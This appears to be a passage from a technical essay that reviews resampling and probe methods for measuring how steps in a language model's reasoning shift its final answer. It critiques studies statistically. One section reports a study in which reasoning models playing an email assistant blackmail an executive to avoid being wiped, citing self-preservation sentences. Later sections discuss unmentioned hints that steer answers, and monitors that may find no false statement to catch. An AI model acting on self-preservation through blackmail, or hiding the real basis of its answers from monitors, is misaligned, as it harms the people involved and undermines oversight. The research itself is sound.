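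Zhao's main result was weaker on new traces. In the pilot, traces whose answer spread never grew were correct 21.9 percentage points more often than the others. In reruns with three new random seeds, the gaps were 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. Accuracy was also higher in the reruns, so new traces may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

### A short checklist

- Save the base path as token numbers, and record the model version, software, number format, template and sampling settings.
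- Use the same settings for base paths and rollouts, and one total length limit for every prefix.
- Sample the prefixes in random order, and repeat one early prefix throughout.
- Compare the value at the bare prompt with the accuracy of ordinary responses.
- Plot unfinished and unreadable rollouts separately, and continue the unfinished ones.
- Read a sample of rollouts from both sides of each important shift.
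- Repeat the most important prefixes in a second inference program.
- Before making a claim about a question, analyse several base paths. For a claim about a model, use several questions as well.

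## Judging reports that reasoning is erratic

A jagged curve needs interpreting even when the sampling has none of these faults. Several papers from 2026 conclude that model reasoning is erratic, usually by applying a criterion to each curve, such as a fall of more than ten percentage points. We can test such a conclusion by calculating how often sampling noise alone would make a curve with no real falls meet the same criterion.

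### Value curves on difficult problems

The most detailed claim comes from Bachmann and colleagues, who sampled 128 responses from each of six models to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. They kept the correct responses and left out problems that a model always solved. They then cut each response into 20 chunks and estimated the value at each cut from 128 rollouts. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number of chunks as 15.) Four labels describe the resulting curves:

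- An *insight* is a rise of at least 0.40 from one cut to the next, not counting the last two steps.
- A *tangent* is a total fall of at least 0.30, which may take several steps.
- A *late spike* means that the value was still below 0.05 at the second-to-last cut, although the answer turned out to be correct.
- A curve is *monotone* if it never falls by more than 0.10 from one cut to the next.

Each cell below gives the share of correct responses with that label, first for AIME 2024 and then for MATH-500, an easier set of competition-style problems.

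| Model | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% / 23% | 5% / 11% | 20% / 1% | 45% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% / 24% | 9.5% / 12% | 14% / 1% | 42% / 41% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46% / 19% | 33% / 21% | 6% / 1.8% | 15% / 31% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 37% / 22% | 40% / 23% | 5% / 1.5% | 17% / 30% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% / 30% | 41% / 40% | 10% / 1.4% | 15% / 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% / 28% | 18% / 35% | 0% / 0.9% | 36% / 45% |

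Curves were steadier on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, where 42% to 73% were monotone across the three models tested. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option questions, the figures for two models were 21% and 26%.

Some claims in the paper's text don't match its tables. It describes half of the AIME curves as monotone, but the average across the six models is 28%. It also describes reasoning models (here the two Qwen3 models) as more erratic and more prone to tangents. But on AIME, the two Llama models had tangents about as often as Qwen3-0.6B and much more often than Qwen3-32B. Monotone curves were slightly less common for Qwen3 than for the other models on AIME, and slightly more common on MATH-500.

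Some individual curves are easy to follow. In one, estimated from 256 rollouts per cut, Qwen2.5-7B has to minimise a radius that depends on the sides of a box. The curve drops sharply when the model tries a standard inequality that gives too weak a bound. It recovers when the model infers from the problem's symmetry that x = y, and rises again when the model finds the root of a cubic equation. The last sharp rise comes at a simple arithmetic step, although the model had just done harder arithmetic reliably.

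A stranger curve comes from Qwen2.5-7B's attempt to write 2024 as a sum of powers of two. The value rises when the model writes that the binary form of 2024 gives the exponents, and again at the word "corresponding". Bachmann and colleagues suggest that this word commits the model to listing the exponents, because without it the model kept calculating and ended up with wrong values. The response has about 600 tokens, so if this curve has about 50 points, like most of the paper's figures, the cuts are about 12 tokens apart and the curve alone may not single out one word. The model's probability for the word would be a quick check, since a very likely token can't raise the value by much.

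### Why correct traces rise on average but not one by one

Bachmann and colleagues expected smooth, rising curves because they had proved that the average value over correct traces never falls. The erratic curves are compatible with that result, though the paper describes them as going against it.

The proof compares two groups of traces that share the same prefix. Let f be the value at that prefix, p₁ the probability of a given next token among traces that will end correctly, and p₀ its probability among those that won't. The model's ordinary probability of writing the token is

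q = f × p₁ + (1 − f) × p₀.

By Bayes' rule, the value after the token is f × p₁/q. Among correct traces the token turns up with probability p₁, so the average new value is

f × (sum over tokens of p₁²/q).

Because p₁ and q each sum to 1, the sum in brackets is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average new value is therefore at least f.

Suppose the value is 0.50 and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.80 or lower it to 0.20. Of the traces that end correctly, 80% took the upper branch, so their average value after the step is

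0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68.

The average has risen by 0.18, but one correct trace in five has just fallen by 0.30.

Similar reasoning limits how common deep falls can be. A trace whose value falls to 0.20 has only a 20% chance of ending correctly. Of the correct traces that pass through a value of 0.50, at most 0.20/0.50 = 40% can later fall to 0.20, which still allows for many real tangents.

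### How often noise breaks the monotone rule

With 128 rollouts at each cut and a true value of 0.50, the difference between neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.0625. A fall of 0.10 is about 1.6 standard errors, and larger falls happen by chance in 5.9% of pairs. A curve with 20 points has 19 pairs, and one such fall breaks the rule. The table shows the result for several curves whose true values never fall.

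| True values at the 20 cuts | Share that noise makes non-monotone |
|---|---|
| 0.50 throughout | 71% |
| 0.50 for ten cuts, then 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.20 or 0.80 throughout | 39% |
| Steady rise from 0.25 to 1 | 14% |
| 0.90 throughout | 9% |

With 15 cuts instead of 20, the first figure would be 60%.

On AIME, between 55% and 85% of curves were not monotone. Noise alone can produce a share of at most 71%, which happens when the true value stays at 0.50 throughout. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B were both at 85%, so at least about half of their curves must contain a real fall. The two Qwen2.5 models were at 55% and 58%, which noise alone could produce, so no such minimum applies to them. Noise is still unlikely to explain all of their falls, since a correct trace has to leave 0.50 at some point, and small models probably start well below it on AIME.

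The erratic label is most doubtful for curves that broke the monotone rule but had no tangent. These curves fell by more than 0.10 in one step without ever losing 0.30 in total, which is what noise around a middling value would look like. On GPQA-Diamond, 79% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's curves broke the monotone rule and only 7% had a tangent, so at least 72% were of this kind. On AIME, the same subtraction gives between 43% and 52% for every model.

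Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.18 would remove most of the problem, because a curve with a constant true value of 0.50 would then exceed it by chance less than 5% of the time. Getting a similar result with the limit at 0.10 would take about 400 rollouts per cut.

### Insights, tangents and late spikes

Sampling noise alone practically never creates an insight. If the true value stayed at 0.50, a chance rise of 0.40 between neighbouring cuts would occur in fewer than one curve in 100 million. Noise can still push a slightly smaller real rise over the threshold. For example, a real rise from 0.30 to 0.65 would count as an insight about 18% of the time.

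The researchers conclude from the many insights that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. That conclusion depends on how long the chunks are. A twentieth of a 600-token response is 30 tokens, but a twentieth of a 12,000-token response is 600 tokens, long enough to contain a gradual climb.

Tangents are also mostly real, though noise exaggerates their size. If the rule compares a high point with any later low point, about one curve in 7,000 with a constant true value of 0.50 would meet it. But if the true value is 0.60 at five cuts and 0.40 at the next five, the highest early estimate and the lowest later one typically differ by about 0.30, so a real fall of 0.20 would count as a tangent about half the time.

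Late spikes tend to disappear in larger models, and the researchers suggest that size suppresses guessing. Higher accuracy alone would also produce this pattern. At most 5% of traces with a value below 0.05 end correctly, so lucky guesses can make up a large share of the correct traces only if the model is usually wrong. A share of 20%, as for Qwen2.5-1.5B, requires an accuracy of no more than about 21% on the included problems. For a model with 80% accuracy, the share can't exceed 1.3%, however often it guesses.

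Bachmann and colleagues also built steadier traces by sampling several candidate chunks at each point and keeping the one with the highest estimated value. The resulting curves rise almost continuously. However, picking the highest estimate favours chunks whose estimates are high by chance. If eight candidates all have a true value of 0.50, and each is estimated from 128 rollouts, the highest estimate averages 0.56. Fresh rollouts along the finished trace would show how much of the rise is real.

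### Five samples per step

Zhao draws far fewer completions, five at each step, and calculates the entropy of their answers. A trace counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Across all 1,319 GSM8K problems, 93.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's monotone traces were correct, compared with 81.7% of its other traces. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

Five completions can divide among answers in only seven ways, with entropies of 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61. A single different answer after a unanimous step raises the entropy from 0 to 0.50. Any two of the seven values differ by more than 0.10, so raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.10 cannot change the results. Zhao reports that it changed nothing and takes this as a sign of robustness, but the result would have been the same whether or not the finding was robust.

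The share of monotone traces also depends on the number of completions. In the pilot it was 84.3% with three completions per step, 73.7% with five and 69.8% with ten, although memory errors removed 88 of the 300 problems from the last run. Sampling noise would produce a similar decline. Suppose that at each of a trace's five steps, the model gives answer A with probability 0.99 and answer B with probability 0.01. The trace would count as monotone 89% of the time with three completions per step, 82% with five and 68% with ten, because a larger sample is more likely to include the rare answer. More sampling eventually removes this effect, but only once the noise is smaller than the tolerance of 0.01. For a constant split of 90% to 10%, that would take about 40,000 completions per step.

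A label this noisy can still predict accuracy. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.60 on the other half, a single wrong answer has the remaining probability, and nothing the model writes before its final answer changes these odds. With five completions at each of five steps, 82% of traces on the easy questions would count as monotone, but only 17% on the hard ones. Monotone traces would then be correct 92% of the time and the others 67%. The label would be a useful warning that the model is unsure, even though the model's uncertainty did not rise during any of the traces.

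This would also explain two of Zhao's other results. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.7% with no rises in entropy to 9.7% with three or more, and the size of the rises did not improve the prediction. If the rises are mostly noise, their number reflects how spread out the answers are, and their size depends largely on which of the seven values happened to come up.

Zhao controlled for difficulty by using the agreement among three complete solutions to each question, and the gap remained between 18 and 24 points at every level of agreement. But three solutions give only a rough measure of difficulty, and in the invented example the gap would still be 20 points among questions on which all three agree. Three-solution voting also predicted accuracy slightly better than the entropy label did. On the 73.7% of questions that each method ranked as safest, accuracy was 70.6% with voting and 68.8%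 with the entropy label.

The label can also miss a complete reversal. If all five completions give answer A at one step and answer B at the next, the entropy is zero at both steps and the trace counts as monotone. Zhao's statement that a monotone trace "never 'changes its mind'" is therefore wrong.

A second set of five completions at every step would show whether the same traces get the same label. Comparing the label with the average entropy over all steps would also help. If the average predicts accuracy equally well, the order of the rises and falls does not improve the prediction.

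### Why studies disagree

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues used hundreds of rollouts and found smooth curves between forks. Du and colleagues found that few steps clearly shift the odds. Much of the apparent conflict between these results and curves that keep rising and falling comes from differences in how the researchers measured.

Even without sampling noise, the same trace could look smooth in one study and erratic in another because the studies cut it at different intervals. Suppose the value really moves by about 0.01 at each token, up or down at random. If a study measured it at every token with 200 rollouts, the curve would look smooth apart from sampling noise. Over a chunk of 30 tokens, the value would typically move by 0.01 × √30 ≈ 0.055. A response with 20 such chunks would then have at least one real fall of more than 0.10 between neighbouring cuts almost half the time.

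Difficulty affects both the real movement and the noise. Problems of moderate difficulty often produce values near 0.50, which have the most room to move and the largest sampling errors. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) extended sampling at 148 points where one to three of the first four continuations had succeeded, and 55 of these points still had three to five successes after eight attempts. Bachmann and colleagues left out problems that a model always solved, while *Forking Fast* used a general exam on which many answers are nearly certain from the start.

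The choice of traces also affects how erratic reasoning looks. Bachmann and colleagues analysed only correct traces, which move more than wrong ones on problems that a model usually fails. The other two studies included wrong traces as well.

Some definitions of a switch count even a small shift in probability as a change of answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each sentence and recorded the most probable answer. On numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's leading answer switched about seven times per trace. Sampling noise didn't affect that count, because they read the probabilities directly from the model. But a shift from 51% to 49% is enough to change the leading answer. When they counted a switch only if the new answer lasted for several sentences, the average fell to 1.6.

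*EntroCoT* (2026) describes a filter for training data that keeps a trace only if its estimated success rate never drops from one segment to the next. If four successive prefixes all have a true success rate of 0.50 and each estimate uses eight rollouts, the filter would reject the trace 89% of the time. It would favour traces where the model completing them is nearly certain, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

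Very small samples can produce false turning points. Bulut defined a breakthrough as the first point where at least 75% of continuations succeed, provided that at least 75% also succeed at the next point. With four continuations per point and a true success rate of 0.50, a single point reaches 75% by chance 31% of the time. If the points are at 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 8,192 tokens, about half of these traces would show a breakthrough even though the true rate never changed. Resampling the ambiguous points removed six breakthroughs and added one.

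Token limits were a bigger problem in that study. Each continuation had only 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so many apparent breakthroughs marked the point where the rest of the solution first fit within that limit. Bulut compared them with fresh attempts with at least the same total budget. Only one of 178 problem-model combinations still met the study's criteria for a breakthrough that depended on the written prefix. Bachmann and colleagues' curves don't have this problem.

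Even the direction of a small shift takes many rollouts to establish. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) reports that estimates of direction are almost always right with 8,192 rollouts, but often wrong with a practical number of rollouts when the model solves a problem only some of the time. *ForkGRPO* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with 16 samples giving the same direction as 32 in 94.8% of cases. But the 16 came from the same 32, so the two estimates would agree about 75% of the time even if no step had any effect.

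### Jumps too large for noise

The table gives the smallest jump between neighbouring estimates, up or down, that noise would produce in at most about 1% of curves. It assumes a constant true value of 0.50, where noise is greatest.

| Rollouts per prefix | Curve with 20 cuts | Curve with 200 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
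| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With five rollouts, even a jump from 0 to 1 occurs by chance in about 4% of 20-cut curves, so no single jump is convincing.

By this standard, the insights that Bachmann and colleagues report are real changes in value, as are any one-step falls of 0.23 or more. Their single falls of between 0.10 and 0.23 need more evidence, which could come from fresh rollouts or from the neighbouring cuts. For example, Du and colleagues found that a self-check raised the probability of an answer from about 52% to about 94%. In a trace of more than 300 steps, two estimates from 50 rollouts each would not quite rule out a chance jump of 0.42. The neighbouring cuts make the jump convincing, because the value was steady before the self-check and stayed at its new level afterwards.

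## What a settled curve explains about the model

If enough rollouts and a faultless procedure give us a curve with the true value at every step, we know how much each written step changed the odds of the final answer, but not why the model answered as it did. The flat parts of the curve are the hardest to interpret.

### What a flat stretch can mean

A step in a flat stretch may contribute nothing, such as a sentence that restates the question. It may be necessary but something the model produces reliably, like the long multiplication mentioned earlier. Or it may express an idea that would appear a few sentences later if the model left it out.

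Du and colleagues distinguish a step's advantage from its *necessity*, which is the difference its absence would make. The advantage equals the necessity times the probability that the model writes something else, by the earlier formula. If the model writes a multiplication with probability 0.999, and the value is 0.90 with it and 0.10 without it, the necessity is 0.80 but the advantage is only 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because an advantage near zero correctly shows that the step adds almost no new information about where the model is heading.

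To help tell the three cases apart, a researcher can also interrupt the model just before the step and ask for an answer, or replace the step and let the model continue.

| Why the stretch is flat | Answer when interrupted before the step | Value after replacing the step | Later text after replacing the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step is idle | Already the usual answer | Unchanged | The idea stays absent |
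| The step is necessary but reliable | Often different | Lower | The idea stays absent |
| The idea would return | Often different | Unchanged | The idea comes back |

Neither test is perfect. An interrupted model may miss an answer it would have reached a sentence later, and replacing a nearly certain step forces the model to continue from text it would almost never write.

A cruder check is to compare accuracy with and without reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Gemma 2 9B spotted anachronisms about equally well without reasoning (87.4%) and with it (87.8%). On logical deduction, reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. A flat curve on the anachronism task is therefore more likely to mean that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, while a flat curve on the deduction task is more likely to mean that the reasoning reliably produces it.

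### Removing an idea from the whole trace

In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues tested whether ideas return. The model plays an email assistant that learns it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and drew 100 rollouts per sentence.

To remove an idea, researchers resample from the sentence that expresses it and search the new text for anything similar. If they find a match, they resample from the matching sentence, and they continue until no match appears. An idea's *resilience* is the number of rounds it survives.

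Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, surviving about one to four rounds. Removing them produced a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which limits the average change in any outcome's probability to about four percentage points. The contrast with planning sentences appeared only when the researchers removed each idea from the whole trace. When they replaced just one sentence, all sentence types looked about equally important, probably because the removed ideas often came back.

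The KL figures are surprisingly small, since chance alone would produce about 0.010 with 100 rollouts on each side and two open outcomes. This may be because nearly all rollouts from these positions ended the same way. If so, the low scores partly reflect where the sentences occur, since no sentence can have much effect once the outcome is nearly certain. A separate experiment gives the finding more support, because inserting self-preservation sentences at various points also left the blackmail rate almost unchanged.

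If removing a sentence has no effect, the model may still have the motive the sentence describes. After the researchers remove "My survival takes precedence", the emails about the shutdown are still in the prompt, and the model can respond to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues therefore call the lack of effect a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part.

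### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Researchers often test a trace by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model itself produced at the same point. Both kinds were chosen because they might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. To get the resampled sentences, they drew many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences were handwritten or came from other models or the same model's other traces.

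Resampled sentences changed the outcome much more than inserted sentences, whose effects clustered near zero. In some cases, resampling eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit what it was doing. Resampled sentences may also have more effect because they are more specific. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to the sentence before it, while the inserted sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" could go anywhere. Having an AI agent choose insertions to which the model assigned higher probability didn't eliminate the difference.

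The researchers also checked how often the model carried on as if nothing had been inserted.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Different model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

The pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. This may be because a correction to a calculation makes sense no matter who wrote it. In decision-making traces, though, a handwritten edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter.

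### Hints that work through many small choices

The next experiment concerns hints that influence a model's answer but are never mentioned in its reasoning trace. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

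They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace, and drew 100 rollouts. They repeated this after every sentence to measure how much of the hint's influence the written text carries by itself. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the trace was kept, with "no single pivot point".

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that without the hint, each step is equally likely to raise or lower the value of answer B by 0.02, so the average shift is zero. If the hint makes upward steps three times as likely as downward ones, the average shift becomes

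0.75 × 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.01.

Over 30 steps, the value rises by 0.30 on average, for example from 0.35 to 0.65. The model could easily have written each step without the hint. Detecting the shift at any single step would take about 9,800 rollouts per prefix, but 40 rollouts at each end are enough to detect the total rise.

The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". One sign is that the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests it reconsidered less.

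The rising curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. The value of the final answer tends to rise along such traces even without a hint, as it does along traces selected for being correct. A fair comparison would use unhinted traces that ended in the same wrong answer. Averaging can also mislead, since 40 curves that each jump at a different place have a smooth average. The researchers plotted ten individual curves, and a change point analysis of all 40 would show how many are gradual.

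### A cue that settles the answer at the start

Du and colleagues also tested a misleading suggestion, but left it in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had overwhelmingly judged that they were. In half of the runs, the prompt added that an expert disagreed.

The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The model's answer matched the expert's view on 37 posts without the cue and on 95 with it. The drop in consequential steps also appeared in the 37 posts where the answer stayed the same, so it wasn't limited to cases where the cue changed the answer.

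The limit on real movement explains much of this result. If 95% of traces end in one answer, the squared shifts in a trace can sum to at most 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 on average, compared with 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 0.23 without the cue. Because the answer was nearly certain from the start, few steps could be consequential, regardless of their content.

This is consistent with the gradual curves in the hint experiment. Du and colleagues left the cue in place, so the value at the first step already includes its effect. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so their curves start near the model's unhinted odds and show only what the text adds. Applying both methods to the same traces would show how much of a suggestion's influence passes through the text.

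In either case, the best measure of the suggestion's total effect is the difference between the two bare prompts' values. A researcher who looked only for consequential steps in the cued traces would find almost none, even though the cue changed 58 of the 100 answers.

### Bias in résumé screening

Some influences appear only when researchers compare many traces. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés and varied the name to suggest different genders and ethnicities. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces, then drew a single rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the share of "yes" answers.

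A single rollout per prefix says almost nothing about one trace, but averaging can make up for that. If a type of sentence appears once in each of the 2,000 traces for a résumé, its average effect has a standard error of up to

√(0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. Many of the published effects are no larger than two or three points, so they could be noise. The sentence "The candidate is John Smith" lowers the share of "yes" by 2.6 points for one résumé and raises it by 1.5 for another. The researchers report that calling a candidate overqualified counts against them, but "So maybe he's overqualified" has a small positive effect in four of their tables.

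A much more convincing effect comes from variants of "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", which raise the share of "yes" for all eight résumés, by about four points on average. The researchers suggest that this sentence leads the model to apply the standard for an interview, which needn't be as high as the standard for a job offer.

The study also shows why a sentence that often accompanies an answer may not have caused it. About 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in "no", but the sentence barely affects the answer because the earlier text has already determined it.

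The same problem weakens one of the study's results. In a statistical analysis without rollouts, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between candidates with a Black woman's name and those with a White man's name. Sentences that only announce the decision could contribute to that figure without causing it.

### Can a reader pick out the important steps?

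Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a person or another model could find the consequential steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated how much that step had changed the odds of the response's final answer. The researchers also trained versions of the same four models on the results of rollouts, and call these trained versions critics.

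They scored both by precision (the share of flagged steps that are consequential), averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. Random guessing would score about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. The best judge scored 0.065 on new traces from familiar problem sets and 0.080 on an unfamiliar set.

Even a perfect reader would not score 1, because the labels come from a finite number of rollouts. The researchers estimated the highest realistic score by using half of the rollouts to predict labels computed from the other half. This "noise ceiling" was about 0.6 on the familiar sets, nine times the best judge's score.

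Training helped the critics mainly on wrong responses, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half of the ceiling. On correct responses they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

The noise ceiling is a benchmark that a trained critic can exceed, because the critic's ratings don't contain the noise in half a set of rollouts. Among the 0.5% of steps that the largest critics rated highest in Qwen3-8B's wrong responses, 63% to 64% were consequential, compared with 57% for the ceiling.

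Reading the text isn't enough to determine a step's advantage, which also depends on what else the model might have written. In the head-of-state example, writing 2024 has an advantage of 0.372 if the model does so with probability 0.6, but only 0.028 if the probability is 0.97, even though the text is identical. Critics can partly learn these alternatives from a model's habits, but a judge not trained on that model has to guess.

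### Has the model settled before the text shows it?

A curve that is high and flat from the first step shows that the final answer is predictable. Researchers can investigate whether the model already has that answer by training a small program, called a probe, to predict it from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as the models answered four-option questions. At each point in a trace, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when interrupted. They also had a separate model, the monitor, read the text so far and identify which answer the text favoured, if any.

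On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the interrupted model predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227.

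Boppana and colleagues call the early pattern "performative" reasoning because the model keeps deliberating in the text after its answer is already predictable. But they told the monitor not to solve the question and to give no answer when in doubt. So the gap shows that the text did not yet contain a stated answer, but it does not show that the model was hiding one. On easy questions, someone who knew the answer could often predict the model's choice too.

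The stopping experiment is better evidence that much of the text was unnecessary for reaching the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

They also counted turning points, where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. According to the paper's summary, turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large changes in belief. This is too strong, because if the traces were equally long, about a quarter of all turning points would be in the confident ones. Turning points also did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.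 The order varied with the model, question set and window length.

Models also repeat themselves after reaching an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times. (They didn't count tentative guesses, so some early changes of mind are missing.)

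They then found a pattern in the activations that differed between high and low stated confidence. Strengthening it partway through a trace removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Weakening it made traces longer. Whether a model writes "Wait" after an answer therefore depends partly on an internal signal of confidence. Much of the checking that follows leaves the answer unchanged, though an occasional check may still catch an error.

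Changing a model's activations can also change its answer. In one example in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, researchers steered a model toward "yes" on a sports question, and it supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This shows that a model can produce reasoning to fit an answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens without interference.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) examined when steering a model by changing its activations stops working. In one trace, Llama-3.2 3B has to work out the profit on a book. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model writes "loss", and nearly all the probability moves to a 3% loss. The researchers could often steer the model to the correct answer before that token, but almost never after it. This fits the idea that the model commits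 to an answer at such a token, but the experiment covered only four examples, with ten steered continuations at each token.

They also used a probe to predict the outcome distribution from the activations at a single token. The average KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.11 when the probe used Llama's activations and 0.19 when it used those of another model reading the same text. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its future answer that is harder to recover from the text alone. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested the probes on other tokens from the ten traces used for training, and neighbouring tokens have similar outcome distributions. When Boppana and colleagues tried simple single-token probes on new questions, accuracy was 32%, close to chance. Probes that combined information from many tokens reached 88%.

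### Forking points or gradual influence

Bigelow and colleagues' Forking Tokens Hypothesis is that single tokens can send a model toward very different answers. If so, these forks are the natural places to look for an explanation. They are also practical to test, because a researcher can swap the token, draw fresh rollouts and check the effect. The jumps that Du and colleagues located in one half of their rollouts nearly always reappeared in the other half.

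Influence may be gradual, because a trace can settle on an answer without any large jump. If the value starts at 0.50 and the trace ends in one of two answers, the squared shifts add up to 0.25 on average. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) shift if that total is spread evenly.

| Number of steps in the trace | Typical shift per step |
|---|---|
| 19 (average number of sentences in the uncued traces) | 0.115 |
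| 144 (average number of sentences in *Thought Anchors*) | 0.042 |
| 4,208 (average number of tokens in *Thought Anchors*) | 0.008 |

If a short trace takes the answer from completely open to certain, some of its steps must cause large shifts. A long trace can do the same while every shift stays below the 0.1 needed to count as consequential. A search for forks would then find none, even though the reasoning had determined the answer.

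A rough estimate suggests that both kinds of movement are substantial. Du and colleagues found about 0.59 consequential steps per trace for the correct answer. If the typical jump was 0.31, as it was for the trace's own answer, these steps contributed about 0.59 × 0.31² ≈ 0.057 to the squared movement of an average trace. The total squared movement depends on how uncertain the answers were at the start. If the total averaged 0.10, the consequential steps account for more than half of it. If it averaged 0.20, they account for a little over a quarter. The researchers have released their rollouts, so others could calculate the share directly.

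Squared movement gives forks more weight, however, because a climb in many small steps adds far less to the total than the same climb in one jump. Such steady drift can't be typical of unselected traces from one prompt, because their average shift is zero at every step. Drift can appear when a hint changes which steps the model tends to write and the researcher measures the value without the hint.

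The better kind of explanation therefore depends on the comparison. A fork is usually the best explanation for why one trace ended in Mia Sara when others from the same prompt ended in Robin Tunney, because the traces had the same odds until they diverged. But when a professor's hint or a candidate's name makes an answer more common, a researcher who looks for a fork in one trace can miss the cause entirely. The researcher has to compare many traces from both prompts, and Macar and colleagues warn that there may be no single false statement for a monitor to catch.
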